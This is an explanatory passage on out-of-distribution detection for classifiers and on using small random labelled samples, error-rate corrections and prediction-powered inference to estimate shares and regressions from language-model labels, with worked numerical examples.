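The choice of which familiar images a test counts as ones to accept can change which method looks best. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) compared confidence with a method called GradNorm on a large photograph collection. Confidence's FPR@95 was 27.54% worse than GradNorm's when the test counted all familiar images, but 16.55% better when it counted only those the model had classified correctly. The usual test penalizes low scores on familiar images that the model gets wrong, even though most users would want low scores on those images.

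Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that scores from a supervised classifier don't measure whether an input is foreign. Confidence measures how sure the model is about which known label to assign, and feature distance measures whether the features are unusual. They trained a small network to tell cars from trucks, and it classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks. A second network, trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, gave dogs nearly the same features as cats, and Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of only 0.537.

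Confidence scores can also wrongly flag inputs from a model's own training distribution. For example, a photograph that shows several objects has more than one correct label, so the model is rightly unsure about it. Across 14 image models and three foreign collections, confidence had an average FPR@95 of 66.5%. Li and colleagues also tested BART, a pretrained language model, after it had been fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Four scores based on the model's outputs had an FPR@95 of 95% to 96% on sentence pairs from image captions, which is no better than guessing, and 83% to 88% on questions about Wikipedia text.

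They then tried the usual remedies:

- Ensembles and Bayesian methods measure how much models that fit the training data disagree. More training data reduces this disagreement, and unlimited data would remove it, but foreign inputs would still exist.
- An extra class for "anything else" works if the foreign examples in training resemble those in use. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class, recognised bottles and cans as foreign but not hamsters and mice.
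- Outlier exposure trains the model to be unsure about a collection of foreign images. It improved the detection of most new classes, but reduced accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%.
- Likelihood measures how common an input is in the source, which is a different question from whether it came from somewhere else. With 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 of cat in equal shares for the two animals, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a model of the breeds would treat every dog as far stranger than any cat.

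Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and foreign images to see how well detection could work. It did better than any detector that used only familiar images, but still made errors. Using only the most informative directions in the features raised Mahalanobis distance's AUROC by over ten points on average. But the best directions for one foreign collection were worse for the others, so a developer who doesn't know which foreign images will arrive can't choose them in advance. In *Expecting The Unexpected*, Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023) had similarly tested detectors on five types of shift and found that those good at recognising new classes were inconsistent on the other types.

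*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) responds that some poor results come from faulty tests. One widely used benchmark included a class from the training data in its "foreign" set, so a detector was penalised for recognising that class as familiar. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper presents its finding as complementary to that of Li and colleagues. It also found that a detector could do better with knowledge of the foreign data than it does without it.

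Li and colleagues call detection with supervised models fundamentally flawed. This seems too strong for a change of domain, where Mahalanobis distance often worked well in Yang and colleagues' tests, and Li and colleagues agree that broad pretraining helps. Their criticism is much more convincing for new classes that resemble old ones, since every detector in the table of image results accepted most of those inputs. It is also convincing as a case against treating high confidence as a sign that an input is familiar.

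### Detection with large language models

Large language models offer new ways to build a detector. For images, a method called EOE uses a language model to suggest classes that might appear but are missing from the training data, so the detector can compare unfamiliar images with them. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) reports that a method using models that process both images and text gets better results than EOE.

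The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a method that compares a text's likelihood under a pretrained language model with its likelihood under a fine-tuned version of the same model. Suppose fine-tuning on film reviews raises the average token probability of a review from 0.05 to 0.10 and lowers that of a political post from 0.05 to 0.04. The ratios are 2 and 0.8, so the post looks unlike the fine-tuning data, even though the original model gave both texts the same average probability. A repeated slogan should also distort the ratio less than it distorts a single model's likelihood, because repetition raises the likelihood under both versions.

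The survey also covers a study of the LLaMA language models in which fine-tuning on source data could improve detection, whereas Uppaal and colleagues got better results without it. Both findings may hold, because fine-tuning can make domains harder to tell apart while sharpening the differences between classes within a domain. Whether it helps probably depends on whether the detector has to catch text from a new domain or from a new class within a familiar domain.

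## What can a small labelled sample from the new domain settle?

People can find a model's wrong answers by reading some of the political posts, even if the posts look normal and the model is confident. Neither a label-free test nor a familiarity score can show the errors in that case. A labelled target sample is a random sample of target-domain items that people have labelled for the quantity of interest. Chen and colleagues consider such a sample essential for anyone who applies a ready-made model to new texts, because accuracy in the training domain is a poor guide to accuracy elsewhere.

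### How precise a sample is

Suppose people label n random posts, and the model agrees with them on a share p. The 95% interval for its accuracy on all the posts is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √[ p(1 − p) / n ]

At 80% accuracy, 100 labels give a margin of error of about 8 points, and 400 labels give about 4. Halving the margin again takes 1,600 labels. The margin barely depends on the total number of posts, so 400 labels measure accuracy on ten million posts about as precisely as on ten thousand. At half a minute per label, one person can produce 400 in under three and a half hours.

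Even 100 labels can reveal the concept shift that no label-free method could detect. A program that classifies tone perfectly would be right about stance on 49% of the Kavanaugh tweets. Its accuracy on a sample of 100 tweets labelled for stance would probably fall between 39% and 59%, which is easy to distinguish from 95%.

This works only if the labels record stance. If the annotators judged tone instead, the same program would score 100%, and more labels would make the analyst more confident in the wrong conclusion.

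The sample must also be random. Suppose that a fifth of the posts are widely shared, and that the model is right about 90% of those but only 60% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 66%. An analyst who labels only widely shared posts will measure about 90%, no matter how many she labels. Labelling only posts found by keyword search, or only posts on which the model is confident, can be misleading in the same way.

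Labels used to adjust a model can't also give a fair test of the adjusted model. Chen and colleagues, who used 250 labelled examples to estimate the share of each label in a new domain, suggest splitting the examples in two. The analyst estimates the shares from one half and measures accuracy on the other, then repeats this with the halves swapped and averages the two accuracies. The final estimate of the shares can then use all the examples.

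A sample can also help identify the cause of a failure. An analyst could have people label the same 200 posts for both tone and stance. If the model gets 93% right on tone and 55% on stance, it is measuring tone instead of stance. If it does badly on both, the analyst can check whether the errors are mostly in short posts, or in posts that name a particular politician. With only 40 errors, only strong patterns will be visible.

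### Correcting a share with error rates

An analyst often wants to know the share of posts that support repeal rather than the label of each post. The model's errors bias the estimate of this share unless its false positives and false negatives happen to cancel out.

Two error rates are enough to correct the bias. Sensitivity, which is the same as recall, is the share of truly positive texts that the model labels positive. Specificity is the share of truly negative texts that it labels negative. If the true share of positive texts is θ, the model's positive labels come from two sources:

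observed share = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this derivation and traces the formula, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to a 1978 paper. If a model labels 55% of posts positive, with sensitivity 0.80 and specificity 0.70, the true share of positive posts is (0.55 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.25/0.50 = 50%.

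The denominator measures how much the model's labels depend on the truth. It is zero for a program that guesses at random. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists better-than-random labels as an assumption of the method. When the denominator is small, dividing by it greatly magnifies any error in the observed share.

Using tone to measure approval of Kavanaugh comes close to this limit. In Bestvater and Monroe's counts, 26.2% of supporters' tweets were positive in tone and 76.6% of opponents' tweets were negative, so the denominator is 0.262 + 0.766 − 1, or 0.028. An error of one percentage point in the observed share of positive tweets therefore changes the approval estimate by about 35 points. The observed share was 24.9%, which the formula correctly converts to 54% approval. A share of 25.9% would have given 90%, and a share of 23.9% would have given 19%. Even with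 a sample of 10,000 tweets, the observed share is uncertain by nearly one point, so the correction is useless here although the program classifies tone perfectly.

The formula cannot recover the true share of positives when a model never gives a positive label, because an observed share of zero always produces an estimate of zero or less. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a language model that checked the work of AI agents found no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23.

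### When source error rates are good enough

Someone with 400 random labels from the target domain has little use for this formula. Suppose half of the 400 posts are positive. Counting the positive labels estimates the share of positive posts in the domain with a margin of error of 5 points. With the error rates in the invented case, the corrected share has a margin of about 8 points because of the uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity.

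The formula is more useful when the error rates come from a large labelled source set and the target has no labels. Using the source error rates is justified under label shift, where the model makes the same errors on each kind of text in both domains and only the mix differs. Lipton and colleagues use this method to estimate target label shares. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes the version for more than two labels, in which a table of how often the model confuses each label with each other label replaces the two error rates, and the program inverts this table instead of dividing.

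Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues applied a version of the method to plankton counts in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). A network trained on images up to 2012 labelled particles photographed underwater as plankton or other organic matter. They measured its error rates on 421,238 labelled images from 2013 and used them to correct its plankton count for 2014. The main change between the years was how common plankton were. The corrected interval contained the count from hand labels, which the uncorrected predictions missed.

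Label shift is plausible for the same instrument in consecutive years, but not for a move from film reviews to political posts. If the tone of the reviews always matches their verdict, a model that reads tone perfectly has a sensitivity and specificity of 1 for the verdict. The formula then leaves the model's estimate unchanged, and the analyst would report that 25% of the Kavanaugh tweets approve of him instead of 54%. Covariate shift can also change the error rates, for example if posts are shorter than reviews and harder to classify.

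It is easy to assume without noticing that error rates measured on one set of data carry over to another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers were similar. The researchers measured its error rates on 164 pairs and applied them to 65,704 pairs. Some of the 65,704 pairs compared two human reviewers, but none of the 164 did, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't test whether the error rates carried over.

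### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and colleagues propose prediction-powered inference, a general method that combines a small labelled sample with a model's predictions for many unlabelled texts. To estimate an average, it takes the average prediction on the unlabelled texts and subtracts the average amount by which the predictions exceed the true labels in the sample.

In an invented example, a model labels 62% of 10,000 posts as supporting repeal. On 400 random posts that people have also labelled, the model's share is 12 points too high. The estimate is therefore 0.62 − 0.12, or 0.50. The standard error is

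√( variance of (prediction − label) / n + variance of predictions / N )

where n is the number of labelled posts and N the number of unlabelled ones. Suppose that the model wrongly labels 64 of the 400 posts as support and misses 16 that do support repeal, so it is 80% accurate. The variance of the differences is 0.20 − 0.12², or 0.186, and the variance of the predictions is 0.62 × 0.38, or 0.236. The standard error is then √(0.186/400 + 0.236/10,000), or 0.022, which gives a margin of 4.3 points.

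The 400 labels alone also give an estimate of 0.50, with a standard error of 0.025 and a margin of 4.9 points. Adding the 10,000 predictions therefore improves precision about as much as adding 110 labels would. More unlabelled posts would hardly help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the first term. A better model would help more. If it were 90% accurate and overestimated the share by 4 points, the combined estimate would be as precise as one from about 920 labels alone.

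A bad model can make the estimate less precise than one based on the labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the predictions a weight, λ, that is chosen from the data. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the model. The table gives 95% margins of error in percentage points for 400 labels. The last column uses the perfect tone reader to estimate approval of Kavanaugh, assuming 10,000 more tweets in the same proportions.

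| Method | Model that is 80% accurate | Perfect tone reader |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 4.3 | 6.4 |
| Prediction-powered, best λ | 3.9 | 4.9 |

Angelopoulos and colleagues found similar gains on real data. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, they needed 189 labelled images with the method and 449 without it. Detecting deforestation in the Amazon took 21 labels instead of 35. Across six problems, the method reduced the number of labels needed by 15% to 60%. In every problem, treating the predictions as true gave an interval that did not contain the right answer.

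The guarantee holds regardless of why the model fails, so it covers concept shift too. The model can be trained in any way, as long as it wasn't trained on the labels used for the correction. The labelled posts must come from the same distribution as the unlabelled ones, unless the analyst knows how the two differ. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) presents a version for analysts who need the labels for both training and correction. It trains on part of the labels, corrects with the rest, and rotates the parts.

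### Correcting a regression

Researchers who study how opinions relate to another variable, such as ideology, need a similar correction. Even the accurate stance classifier for the Kavanaugh tweets underestimated the link between ideology and approval. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) reports a simulation in which the labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% confidence intervals for a regression coefficient contained the true value only 40% of the time.

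Their method, design-based supervised learning, replaces each label in the regression with

prediction + (R/π) × (human label − prediction)

where R is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that the analyst would choose that text for labelling. If 400 of 10,000 posts are chosen at random, π is 0.04.

Suppose the prediction for a post is 0.7 and the correct label is 1, because its author supports repeal. The post enters the regression as 0.7 if nobody labels it, and as 0.7 + 25 × 0.3, or 8.2, if someone does. The average over the random choice is 0.96 × 0.7 + 0.04 × 8.2, which is exactly 1, although neither value is a sensible label by itself. The same calculation works for any prediction, however wrong, because the analyst knows π. For a simple share with equal sampling probabilities, the method reduces to prediction-powered inference.

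The probability of being sampled can differ between posts, as long as the analyst knows each probability and none is zero. For example, an analyst could label a tenth of the posts by conservatives and a hundredth of the others. All the target posts must be available when the analyst draws the sample, so the method can't correct the model on posts that nobody has written yet.

Egami and colleagues also tested the method with 100 human labels per dataset, using the language model Flan-UL2. On a misinformation task, the model was 78% accurate, but its estimate of the share of misinformation was off by 9 points. The corrected estimate had almost no bias, and its typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone. On a toxicity task, where the model was only 57% accurate, the typical errors were 4.9 and 5.0 points, so the correction kept the poor model from making the estimate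 worse, but the model added very little information to the human labels.

### Wrong conclusions from language-model labels

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often researchers would reach a wrong conclusion if they used a language model's labels without correction. They collected 37 labelling tasks, including stance, ideology and misinformation, from 21 datasets and had 18 language models label the texts with several prompts each.

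They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran each test once with human labels and once with each set of model labels. A conclusion counted as wrong if the model labels showed a significant effect where the human labels showed none, showed none where the human labels showed one, or reversed the effect's direction. The overall risk is the average of the first error's rate and the combined rate of the other two.

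| Source of labels | False effects | Missed effects | Reversed effects | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

If a model's errors were unrelated to the groups being compared, they would mostly hide effects, as random labels do. The 26% rate of false effects therefore suggests that the models make different errors on different groups. A high F1 score did not guarantee a low risk, since some combinations of model and prompt scored 0.93 on one task and still had a risk of 50%.

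A dishonest researcher could also choose the model and prompt that give the result they want. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant effect.

These figures have three weaknesses. The human labels came from limited samples, so they sometimes lead to the wrong conclusion too. A result also counts as an error if it falls just above the significance threshold with human labels and just below it with model labels. The rate of false effects reached nearly 70% close to the threshold, but it stayed high further away, so borderline cases don't explain all of them. Finally, the models tested are well behind current ones, although the largest were only slightly better than the medium-sized ones.

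With human labels for 100 randomly chosen texts and no model, the rate of false effects was about 10%. Adding uncorrected model labels for the remaining texts raised the rate to 30–38%, because nearly all the model's errors stayed in the data. With 1,000 human labels alone, the overall risk fell to about 20%, which was lower on average than with any method that used a language model.

Baumann and colleagues' results seem to conflict with the gains from prediction-powered inference. They tested design-based supervised learning and a related method. Both reduced false effects, but they missed far more real effects than an uncorrected mixture of labels and predictions did, by up to 60 percentage points. Part of that difference arises because the uncorrected mixture produces intervals that are too narrow, so it detects more effects. The corrected intervals are also guaranteed to be valid only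 in large samples. Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, compared the two correction methods at realistic sample sizes and found a trade-off between bias and variance. An analyst with several hundred labels should therefore compute the answer from the labels alone first, and use predictions only if they clearly narrow the interval.

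### Old labels, rare cases and disagreement

A sample describes only the period it came from, so labels from the first week of a campaign can't reveal that a phrase turns ironic in the fifth. If accuracy is 80%, labelling 50 new posts each week gives a margin of error of 11 percentage points for that week. Pooling eight weeks reduces the margin to 4 points but can hide a recent change.

Rare cases need many more labels. If the ironic phrase appears in 1% of posts, a random sample of 400 will contain about four posts with the phrase, too few to measure the model's accuracy on such posts. Getting 100 of them would take about 10,000 random labels. An analyst who already suspects the phrase can instead take a collection of 10,000 posts and label all 100 that contain it, plus 300 of the other 9,900. Each of those 300 then counts as 33 posts. Missing the phrase matters little for the overall share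 of support, because 1% of posts can't change that share by more than one point.

All these methods treat the human labels as correct, and Egami and colleagues warn that their results depend on this assumption. If a model is 80% accurate but annotators mislabel 10% of posts at random, the measured accuracy will be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%, and extra labels will only narrow the interval around 74%. Bestvater and Monroe's two coders agreed on the tone of the Kavanaugh tweets 81% of the time. With only two possible labels, no model could have agreed with the coders more than 90.5% of the time on average.

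Careful annotators may also disagree about the concept. A post that says "Fix this law, don't scrap it" criticises the law but opposes repeal. One annotator might count it as opposition to repeal, and another as support for the campaign against the law. If a tenth of posts are like this, the choice of definition can change the measured share by 10 points, twice the sampling margin of 400 labels. More labels can't settle which definition is right, so the analyst has to choose one before the annotators start or report the share under both.
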